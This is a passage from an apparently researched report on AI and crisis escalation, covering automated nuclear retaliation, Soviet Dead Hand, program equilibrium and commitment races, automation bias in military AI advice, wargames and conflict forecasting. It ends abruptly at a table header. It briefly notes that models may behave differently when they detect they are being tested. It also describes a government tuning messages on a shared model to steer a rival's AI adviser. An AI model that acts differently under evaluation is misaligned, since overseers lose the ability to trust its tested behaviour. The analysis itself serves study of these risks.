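The climbers' situation differs in one respect, because the danger ends as soon as one of them gives in. If the defender would switch the machine off once the challenger backed down, the risk of a mistake would add to the pressure to back down.

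### What British voters and MPs said

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable in three preregistered survey experiments in the United Kingdom. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected such an attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order, and in the automated version, the system is switched on.

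The table shows how answers to the automated version differed from answers to the other one.

| Respondents | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Willingness to back down | Perceived chance of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
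| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the first survey, 20% of respondents strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. But between 42 and 47% still supported crossing it, perhaps because Britain is bound to defend Estonia, a NATO member. The second survey used weaker wording that left out the statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision.

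The public's answers don't fit the simple theory well. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived chance of a launch if NATO crossed the line by about as much as it raised the perceived chance of a mistaken launch if NATO didn't. Backing down therefore reduced the risk by about as much as it did without automation, so by the formula above, automation should have added almost nothing to deterrence. Respondents may have assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO backed down, or they may have reacted to a frightening machine without comparing the two risks.

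Automation lowered the MPs' support for crossing the line by about 9 percentage points, or roughly ten MPs, even though it did not make them think a launch more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge and wanted to avoid the worst case. Alternatively, MPs may have thought that an unprecedented machine would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

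Making the threat explicit may matter more than automating it. *Out of the Loop* also reports MPs' answers to a vaguer warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons. On a seven-point scale, an explicit threat under Putin's control raised their opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points compared with the vague warning, and automation added another 0.18. On a yes-or-no measure, however, automation accounts for about 9 of the 13 percentage points between the vague warning and the automated threat. With only 117 MPs, estimates of how much each factor contributed are imprecise on both measures.

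The surveys also leave out the hardest part of making such a threat, which is proving that the machine exists and is switched on. Respondents read that intelligence agencies had confirmed both, but a real government would have to find out for itself, and its opponent would have every reason to lie. The respondents' answers had no consequences, and few MPs would take part in the actual decision. All three experiments used one crisis, with one country making the threat and one receiving it.

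### What did the Soviet Union build?

The best-known real system of this kind is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, often called Dead Hand. Its basic purpose is well established. If an attack destroyed the normal lines of communication, special rockets would take off and transmit launch orders directly to missile silos.

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test of the system on 13 November 1984, drawing on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it and with US officials. The General Staff sent a message that allowed a radio station near Moscow to issue launch orders on its own. The station sent an order to a rocket at a test site, the rocket relayed it from space, and a missile in Kazakhstan took off towards Kamchatka. According to Blair, everything was automatic except for mechanical procedures carried out by a small crew.

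Even people who worked on the system disagree about whether it could trigger a launch without a human decision. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon, recorded two conflicting accounts. In one, from December 1992, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said that sensors for light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger a launch without anyone pushing a button. He added that the system was off and would be turned on only in a crisis.

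Nine months later, Viktor Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed this automatic trigger, but that the chief of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's own recommendation. The trigger "was never realized", according to Hines and colleagues' summary of the interview. Both records are based on notes rather than tapes, so the note-taking could explain some of the conflict.

A 1985 document supports Surikov. In it, Oleg Belyakov, a senior Communist Party official responsible for the arms industry, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had received too little attention. He would have had little reason to write this if the Soviet Union already had one. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Podvig, 2006) quotes the passage and concludes that nobody ever built the automatic version. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*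 (Podvig, 2025) adds that a reserve command post could order a launch if it confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. We don't know how much freedom its operators had, but someone would still have had to assess the situation.

Belyakov's proposal included "a notification to the adversary". Schelling's logic requires one, because a driver who secretly removes the steering wheel doesn't make the other driver swerve. Yet according to Podvig, the Soviet Union never tried to explain its command system to the United States. Perimeter could help Moscow retaliate, but it could hardly deter an opponent that didn't know about it.

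### Programs that read each other

Software agents might avoid this secrecy problem by showing each other their code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea, called *program equilibrium*, in 2004. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains it with the one-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program instead of a move, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses.

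One such program, called CliqueBot, follows this rule: "If the other program's code is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." With the payoffs used earlier, two CliqueBots cooperate and get 3 points each. A player who switches to a program that always defects gets 1, because CliqueBot defects too. A player who switches to one that always cooperates gets nothing. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so cooperation is stable even though there is no second round in which to punish a defector. (Two programs that always defect are also stable, so open code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.)

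CliqueBot is fragile, because one extra space in the other program makes it defect. A more robust program, DupocBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof within a length limit, and otherwise defects. When two DupocBots meet, both find a proof and cooperate if the limit is high enough, even though it seems circular for each to cooperate only if it can prove that the other will.

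In practice, reading code is hard. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

Language models can read such programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones.

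An error rate of 12% would still be a problem between agents that cooperate only with programs they recognise as cooperative. If each independently recognises the other 88% of the time, both do so only 77% of the time. The models also made more mistakes with strategies that involve chance, so a threat that leaves something to chance could be especially hard to communicate through code.

### The race to commit first

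Visible commitments can also make conflict more likely. Suppose two agents, A and B, have to divide 100 points. Each can stay flexible or bind itself to demand 80 and accept nothing less. The table shows A's points first, then B's.

| | B stays flexible | B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| A binds itself | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

An agent that binds itself first, and shows this to the other, gets 80 points, because the other can then choose only between 20 and nothing. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the other does, which creates a *commitment race*. If both commit before seeing the other's commitment, both lose. When they choose without seeing each other's choice, one equilibrium is for each to bind itself 60% of the time. Both are then bound in 36% of cases, and each gets 32 points on average, compared with 50 if neither could commit.

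The race also gives an advantage to agents that don't read their rival's code. An agent that reads the code and chooses its best response is easy to exploit, because the rival can submit a program that always demands 80. The agent could protect itself by committing to accept no less than 50, as long as the rival learns of this before making its own commitment. But two such agents can still clash if they have different ideas of a fair share, for example if one insists on 50 and the other on 60.

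In the island dispute, one navy might program its frigate to fire a warning shot at any armed boat within five miles. The other might program its patrol boats to return any fire. Either rule alone could make the other side more careful, but together they guarantee an exchange of fire the first time a patrol boat drifts too close, even if both governments would have preferred to ignore the intrusion.

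### Could a language model keep a commitment?

An opponent will believe that a program binds its owner only if the opponent can inspect the program, verify that it is the one running, and be confident that the owner won't change it later. Current language models do badly on all three conditions.

Opponents usually can't inspect the models. Duclaux and colleagues note that outsiders can question a deployed model without seeing its *weights*, the numbers that determine its answers. Even with published weights, an opponent couldn't read off the model's next move as they could from a short program. They could instead run a copy many times. If the copy retaliated in all 300 simulated attacks, its true rate of retaliation under those conditions would probably be above 99%. But the copy would need the same prompt, tools and history as the real system, and Chupilkin's results suggest that models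 may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

To verify that the machine is running the program the opponent inspected, someone could compare a digital fingerprint of that program with one taken from the machine. The opponent would have to trust the equipment that takes the second fingerprint or send an inspector, and few armed forces would let a rival's inspector near their weapons.

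The owner's easiest way out of the threat is to change the machine later, since editing a prompt or replacing a model takes minutes. In the repeated games that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran, each agent saw its rival's code from the previous round, but both could rewrite their programs before the next. Like a reputation, the code was evidence of what the rival had done and might do again, but it did not commit the rival to doing it.

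A language model may also be a poor choice for carrying out a threat that a human would want to abandon. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter as saying that a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". That is true of a simple tripwire but less clearly true of a language model. Claude Opus 4.6 usually held back in Touchent's board game, so an opponent might reasonably hope that such a model would hold back again.

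A short conventional program has clear advantages over a language model for making a commitment believable. For example, a company could publish the few lines of code that limit what its network-defence agent may block. The agent could still use a language model to analyse traffic, as long as the model cannot change those limits.

### When automation calms a crisis

Guaranteed retaliation can give leaders a reason to wait. Thompson (2009) explained in Wired that after an ambiguous radar signal, Soviet leaders could turn on the Perimeter system and wait for more evidence, knowing that it could still retaliate if the attack was real. One of his interviewees said its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads", in a passage reproduced in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*.

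This benefit has to outweigh the danger the machine adds. Suppose a crisis has a 5% chance of producing a false alarm, and leaders who fear losing their ability to retaliate would launch in one out of ten such cases. The risk of war by mistake is then 0.5%. If leaders who have the machine always wait, it makes the crisis safer as long as its own chance of a mistaken launch is below 0.5%. Nobody knows the real figures. RAND lists Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three ways an unintended nuclear war could start.

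The risk of launching on a false alarm depends on what triggers the machine. Perimeter's reserve command post had to confirm nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, whereas the system in Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario reacts to early-warning data. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely indicated that the United States had launched several missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, recognised the alarm as false. That alarm might have set off a machine triggered by satellite warnings alone, but not one that waited for explosions.

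A few analysts want the United States to consider an automated system too, because fast or stealthy weapons could leave leaders too little time to order retaliation. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, nearly all scholars, including those relatively optimistic about automation, see substantial risk in removing humans from the decision.

Machines could also make promises of restraint believable, and mistakes in carrying out such promises are usually less dangerous. If a program that blocks first strikes blocks too much, the result is a missed attack rather than an accidental one. A binding promise from a rival that is growing stronger could solve Fearon's commitment problem. In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma by Duclaux and colleagues, programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other.

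In a military conflict, though, an opponent can learn from a published rule exactly how far it can go without provoking a response, and published code may help it find a weakness to attack. A promise in code also covers only the systems that run the code, so a navy could prove that its frigate will never fire first and then attack first with a submarine.

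## Does AI advice make human leaders more likely to escalate?

An AI system that cannot give orders can still influence a crisis, because leaders act partly on advice. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject one despite good reasons to accept it.

Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both led to deaths. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automatic identification of aircraft contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to a habit of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026)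 reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected the result.

### From advice to action

Suppose a minister asks an AI system for advice when the patrol boat returns to the disputed island. The minister is unlikely to choose an option that nobody has mentioned, so the system makes escalation more likely if it lists "seize the boat" and less likely if it lists "call the other navy's duty officer". In the George Mason game about Taiwan, Jaffer and Jones found that GPT-4 tried to cover nearly every aspect of the situation in each turn, while the human committee concentrated on a few large decisions. A long list may include a way to avoid escalation that the staff overlooked, but a busy minister may not read far enough to find it.

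The order of the list matters for the same reason. Ranking a warning shot above a phone call means weighing control of the island against the risk of war, and a minister who sees only the ranking may not notice that it depends on that judgement.

Confident wording can make an AI's guess look like a fact, as when a model gives "an 85% chance of a landing today" after learning from hardly any comparable cases. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026) argues that AI advice speeds up decisions to use force and creates an illusion of certainty. The argument rests on theory and on alleged uses of AI for targeting in Gaza and Ukraine. Related evidence comes from wargames about cyberattacks with 580 players. Jacquelyn Schneider, who led them, told the Hoover Institution that cyber operations fuelled escalation through misplaced confidence, not fear. An AI adviser that stated its uncertainty clearly might make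 escalation less likely.

If a minister must answer by noon, an AI assessment that takes ten minutes instead of two hours leaves more time to think. But the minister may just answer sooner, and then the other government has to hurry too. In an Arctic wargame that Wolfe describes, some of the NATO officers said the AI playing Russia responded so quickly that they were under constant pressure, though the scenario itself may have caused some of that pressure.

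Finally, if AI replaces human analysts, leaders may hear fewer objections, because fewer people in the room will know enough to disagree with an estimate. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, expect AI to affect groupthink as well as speed and perception. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns of unintended escalation even when a human formally remains in control. A government could reduce this risk by assigning one official, or a second AI system, to argue against the first recommendation.

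### Friend or enemy?

The largest experiments on AI advice in a military setting measured how much people rely on a machine. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

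People changed their first answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts about half of all first answers, so people probably changed their answer in a little under half of the disagreements. With AI advice, the estimated rate of changing answers was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25% among people with more, and then fell to 16% among those with the most.

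Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. The drop in overconfidence among the most knowledgeable participants is less certain than the rise among those who knew a little, because few participants knew much about AI. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on a knowledge scale from 0 to 1. Changing an answer after getting advice was also not necessarily a mistake, since half of the advice was right.

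Kahn and colleagues separated good advice from bad. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants in the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Except for its first row, the table covers the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
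|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for knowledge of AI and for practice scores. The adjustment for practice scores matters because the public scored barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Military training may explain the gap, but so may the three years between the two surveys, during which chatbots became common.

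The last row probably overstates how often both groups rejected AI advice, so it isn't good evidence that they distrust AI. The researchers counted advice as followed only if a participant changed an answer to match it. A cadet who was right from the start, and whose answer the AI confirmed, therefore seems to count as rejecting the advice. About half of the cadets' 516 rounds contained correct advice, so taking their 229 "rejections" at face value would mean that they turned down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations.

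Neither experiment measured escalation, because participants didn't have to decide whether to shoot, and a wrong identification could prevent an attack as well as cause one. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) studied only trust. In October 2023, senior American officers read descriptions of AI-enabled military technology in a large war and rated their trust in it on a scale from 0 to 1. Their trust averaged 0.68 for systems with some human control and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. The officers received no advice from AI.

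### A false alarm with an AI adviser

An experiment for an undergraduate thesis measured decisions to attack by putting 113 people in a position like Stanislav Petrov's during the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Participants faced five crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 1 minute and 45 seconds to study 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch, and decide whether to strike first.

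After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI system gave a 67% chance of a launch and recommended a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

| Group | Attacked in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had been right in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one obvious error earlier | 9.1% |

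Given the total of 113 people, these percentages correspond to 3 of 34, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44. Because the groups are so small, the true difference between the first two could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 41 percentage points. Four correct forecasts were also a weak reason to trust the system, because a system that is right only 84% of the time has an even chance of getting four in a row right.

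More than two-thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise, and no group received the same warning from a human. Some of the effect may come from receiving a warning at all, rather than from receiving it from an AI. Language models that took the same test also deferred to the AI. With the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 attacked in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four of ten. Neither model attacked in any run without it. So if one AI system receives another's warning and repeats it, a leader may mistake a single error for two independent opinions.

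The experiment can't show that AI advice makes attacks more likely overall, because the AI recommended an attack every time in the fifth crisis. Suppose leaders without AI attack at a rate $b$, the AI recommends an attack at a rate $f$, and a share $s$ of leaders do whatever it recommends. The rate of attack with AI is then

$$(1-s)\,b + s f$$

Automation bias therefore moves leaders' attack rate from $b$ towards $f$, whether $f$ is higher or lower. In the experiment, $b$ was 8.8%, $f$ was 100% and the result was 31.4%, so $s$ was about 25%. If the AI had recommended an attack in 20% of such false alarms, 11.6% of participants would have attacked. If it had recommended one in 2%, only 7.1% would have attacked, which is fewer than without AI.

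This calculation assumes that people defer to calming advice as readily as to alarming advice, which the experiment didn't test. It also requires knowing how often models and leaders would choose force in the same crisis, and the comparisons between models and human experts had mixed results.

Better systems may not solve the problem, because people may become less likely to catch errors as errors become rarer. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

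### Wargames with AI in the room

The best-known wargames on this subject tested effects of AI other than its advice. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games in early 2023 with 29 players, each of whom had at least ten years of national security experience. The players led a fictional nuclear power against a rival whose moves the organisers had scripted to become steadily more severe. Only one of the two groups knew how far the rival had built AI into its military and government.

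The groups did not differ significantly in the overall severity of their opening moves or in their estimates of nuclear risk. But after the rival launched widespread conventional strikes, the players who knew little about its AI responded with significantly more force. They hoped a strong conventional response would make up for what they didn't know and end the fighting sooner.

CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. The games are weak evidence for this because both groups faced a rival with AI, and there was no comparison group without it. With about 15 players per group, a yes-or-no measure would reliably detect only differences of around 50 percentage points or more. The finding about uncertainty is more useful because it suggests that secrecy about AI could contribute to escalation.

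In Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas's *AI GONE AWRY Game* (2024), participants from government, the military, industry and academia had to decide how to use a new AI tool in a crisis over Taiwan. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that its game on AI in a US-China crisis had drawn about 300 players, who generally didn't trust the AI. They hedged and wanted some human control, even if that reduced effectiveness. But the AI in that game controlled a weapon, and people who refuse to let an AI fire may still accept its estimate of what the enemy will do next.

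### When both leaders have an AI adviser

None of these experiments gave leaders on both sides AI advisers, but simple models show what could matter. Suppose each government in the island dispute has an AI adviser with a 5% chance of wrongly predicting an attack.

| | Different models, independent errors | Same model, same errors |
|---|---|---|
| At least one government gets a false alarm | 9.75% | 5% |
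| Both governments get a false alarm | 0.25% | 5% |

Two governments that use the same model face roughly half the risk of war they would with separate models if one false alarm is enough to start it, but 20 times the risk if war starts only when both expect an attack. Real cases would fall in between, because the governments would give the model different intelligence and instructions. In the nuclear benchmark, models also gave different advice depending on the country they were advising.

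If two governments use the same model, one could also manipulate the other. It could test thousands of draft messages on its own copy and send the one that most often leads the model to recommend a concession. To make this harder, the other government would have to keep its adviser's instructions and data secret.

Different models can misjudge the balance of power in incompatible ways. In the earlier example of bargaining over the waters around the island, the waters are worth 100 and war costs each side 10. If the advisers put their own sides' chances of winning at $p_1$ and $p_2$, a deal that both sides prefer to war exists only if

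$$p_1 + p_2 \le 1.2$$

Suppose each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of what is at stake by fighting. If each leader's AI adviser overstates its own side's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, and the leaders believe it, there is no deal that both would prefer to fighting. Payne sees an optimism bias in GPT-5.2 that resembles human wishful thinking, and two advisers with this bias could cause this problem. Advisers can also misread each other's intentions. GPT-5.2, for example, wrongly attributed the gaps between Claude's announcements and its moves to poor self-calibration.

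A shared AI adviser could help if it gave both governments the same accurate estimate. But each government would still need a reason to believe the estimate, and each would want to hide its weaknesses from a system its rival also uses.

### How AI advice could calm a crisis

Leaders without AI also misjudge their rivals, overlook options and act in haste. CSIS argues that algorithms should support deterrence to the extent that they reduce uncertainty. For example, an AI adviser with years of shipping data might show that a patrol boat appears every spring, when the fishing season opens. A system that quickly checks a radar warning against other sensors could give a leader a reason to wait.

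CSIS also expects a system trained on past events to treat a new deployment as routine, because wars are rare in the data. This would prevent some false alarms, but the system could miss a real attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that early-warning systems would have to train on simulated attacks, since there are hardly any real nuclear attacks to learn from. It also suggests that awareness of AI's risks might make leaders more cautious about when they use it.

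RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues for using language models to widen the range of options considered. Its author gives a model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human wargames, then uses it to explore American nuclear strategy in a conflict over Taiwan in 2030 and a conflict with both China and Russia in 2035. The exercise is meant to explore possibilities rather than predict what will happen. Using a model this way seems safer than asking it for a recommendation during a crisis, because analysts have months to reject a bad idea.

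Researchers could test the calming effect by repeating the false-alarm experiment with an AI that recommends waiting. They should choose a crisis in which about half of the participants would attack without advice. If a quarter of people defer to the AI, the share who attack should fall from 50% to about 38%, and roughly 250 people per group would be enough to detect that drop reliably. In the original crisis, where only 8.8% attacked without advice, they would need about 2,300 people per group.

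### AI in the Iran war

The best-documented military uses of AI advice concern targeting. Israel has used systems called Gospel and Lavender in Gaza to recommend targets and search for suspected combatants, and Ukraine uses several systems to combine battlefield data. The United States uses Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to Kahn and colleagues, a US Army corps used it before 2026 to match, with 20 people, the targeting performance of a 2003 operation that used more than 2,000.

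The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that Maven got information to senior American commanders in minutes, when it used to take hours or days. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, although each could have been reviewed for longer if several teams worked at the same time.

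One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

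Without the investigation's findings, outsiders cannot tell whether automation bias contributed. Outdated intelligence can mislead people with or without AI, so investigators would need to know what the system displayed and what the reviewers checked. The strike is also not evidence about strategic advice, because the leaders had already decided to go to war. Lushenko notes that American officials have experimented with AI in strategic deliberations, but such uses leave far less public evidence than an air strike.

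### What do the pledges on nuclear weapons cover?

At least four of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly committed to human control of nuclear decisions. In a July 2022 paper, the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both commitments are political, and neither includes a way to check compliance. Congress declared in the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires human action.

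These commitments rule out a machine that launches on its own, but they put few limits on AI advice. The word "informing" in the 2022 paper covers the information a leader receives, but a government could argue that it has kept humans involved if an officer reads an AI system's warning and passes it on. The agreement between Biden and Xi doesn't mention advice. In the false-alarm experiment, a human made every decision to attack, so a rule that requires only a human decision would have allowed every attack.

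The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which about 60 countries have endorsed, deals with advice more directly by calling on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and be less prone to automation bias. It isn't binding and doesn't specify what the training should include. Training could include practice with a system that sometimes fails, since the false-alarm participants who had seen the AI make an obvious error attacked about as rarely as those who had no AI.

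## Which early-warning signs could be used, and how well could they work?

Researchers were forecasting wars between and within states long before anyone put AI agents in a crisis. Some publish their forecasts before the events, so outsiders can check how accurate the forecasts were.

### The record of conflict forecasting

The best-documented system is the Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), run by researchers in Oslo and Uppsala. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which 13 teams predicted how many people would die each month in armed conflicts involving a state. They made predictions for every country, for squares about 55 kilometres wide in Africa and the Middle East, or for both. The teams had data up to April 2024 and forecast July 2024 to June 2025, so nobody could adjust a model to fit the outcome.

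About 87% of country-months and 99% of square-months have no deaths at all, which makes a single predicted number nearly useless as a warning. A 1% chance of 120 deaths averages 1.2 deaths, and so does an 80% chance of one death with a 20% chance of two. The teams could therefore submit up to 1,000 possible values for each forecast, to show how likely each outcome was. The main score compares these values with the actual number of deaths $y$:

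$$\text{CRPS} = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are two values drawn independently from the forecast, and $E$ stands for the average. A lower score is better, and for a single predicted number the score is the size of the error. Suppose one forecaster predicts no deaths, and another gives a 10% chance of 100 deaths and a 90% chance of none. They score 0 and 1 respectively if nobody dies, and 100 and 81 if 100 people die. The second forecaster does better on average whenever the true chance of those deaths is above 5%.

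Hegre and colleagues also scored some very simple forecasts for entire countries:

| Year | No deaths anywhere | Last known month continues | Any of the past 12 months could recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 14.5 |
| 2019 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| 2020 | 32.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 |
| 2021 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 76.9 |
| 2022 | 121.0 | 131.0 | 124.0 |
| 2023 | 53.5 | 679.0 | 50.4 |
| Average | 56.8 | 158.2 | 49.4 |

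In 2019, forecasting from the past 12 months cut the error by 60% compared with predicting no deaths. In 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, it did slightly worse than predicting no deaths. The 679 in 2023 probably comes from Ethiopia, where the war in Tigray was extremely deadly in October 2022, the last month in the data, before a peace agreement in November.

More complex models have also often failed to beat simple forecasts. In an earlier ViEWS contest to predict changes in deaths, most entries did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change. Even sophisticated models missed outbreaks of violence in previously peaceful places. Unlike continuing wars, new ones have no record of recent deaths for models to learn from, and they are so rare that a model can score well by almost never predicting one.

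Fast changes cause both misses and false alarms. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a statistical model that missed the spread of fighting in Mali and along the border between Sudan and South Sudan. The model also predicted conflict in parts of north-eastern Nigeria where fighting had decreased after the armed group Boko Haram retreated in 2015. The paper argues that the long-term danger there never went away, so some of these false alarms may have identified a real risk. That is plausible, but a forecaster could excuse any false alarm this way. It would be fairer to check whether places with a predicted risk of 20% see violence about 20% of the time.

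### Can language models do better?

AI systems now roughly match the best human forecasters on general questions about the future. In 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). In another Metaculus contest that summer, ten professionals outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). On a yes-or-no question, that lead is like giving the actual outcome a probability of 60.2% instead of 60%. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points, which is like giving the actual outcome 60% when the bots gave it 49%.

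The best-known claim that AI matches superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) is the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench is the institute's own test. But the institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises the comparison for this reason.

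Another objection is that many AI forecasters may start from someone else's good estimate. Part of ForecastBench uses questions from prediction platforms and gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 forecasters did worse than the price and that none clearly beat it. Forecasters would have no market price to start from in a dispute between two companies' network-defence agents.

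Results on armed conflict are much weaker. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B, an older model, 60 days of data on conflicts in Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. The model had to predict whether deaths over the next two weeks would rise more than 30% above their recent level. They did in 65 of the 310 test cases (21%). All the test cases came later than the cases set aside for training.

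The main measure, F1, combines the share of escalations that the model caught ($R$) and the share of its warnings that were right ($P$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table adds a program that warns every time. The shares of correct warnings are calculated from the published results.

| Method | Escalations caught | Warnings that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model once | 39% | 22% | 0.278 |
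| Best method | 68% | 26% | 0.379 |
| Warning every time | 100% | 21% | 0.347 |

In the best method, the model identified a cause of uncertainty, such as conflicting sources, and then took a step to address it, such as comparing them. This method gave about 167 warnings, of which 44 were right. Its lead over a program that always warns could be due to chance. When asked only once, the model missed all the escalations in Myanmar, and its warnings were right hardly more often than random ones. The best method had mixed results in 12 other countries. Newer models might do better, but good results in forecasting elections or share prices don't show that they would.

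A model's forecast can improve an existing estimate even when the model is less accurate. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested four older models on 4,974 questions that already had forecasts from markets, crowds or statistical models. The best model's squared error was 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts, but combining the two gave an error 3.35% lower than the existing forecasts alone. The improvement was about half as large when the models saw the existing forecast first. A crisis team should therefore ask a model for its estimate before showing it the analysts' estimate.

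Leaders in a crisis mostly need conditional forecasts, such as how the other navy will react if they send a frigate. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these as a remaining challenge for AI. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) nevertheless proposes using AI to estimate how China would respond to American strikes. In its invented example, destroying a naval base on Hainan leads to a 10% chance of a nuclear attack on Guam. Nobody could check such a number, because there have been no comparable strikes. Even if the true chance were 10%, it would take 29 such strikes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one nuclear response.

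### How well did Payne's models predict each other?

The table shows how far off the models were when they forecast their opponent's next move, in points on Payne's escalation ladder. A positive bias means opponents were more aggressive than the model expected. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming they all cover the same turns.

| Model | Average error | Average bias | Average error when the forecast was too low | Share of forecasts that were too low |
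|---|---|---|---|---|
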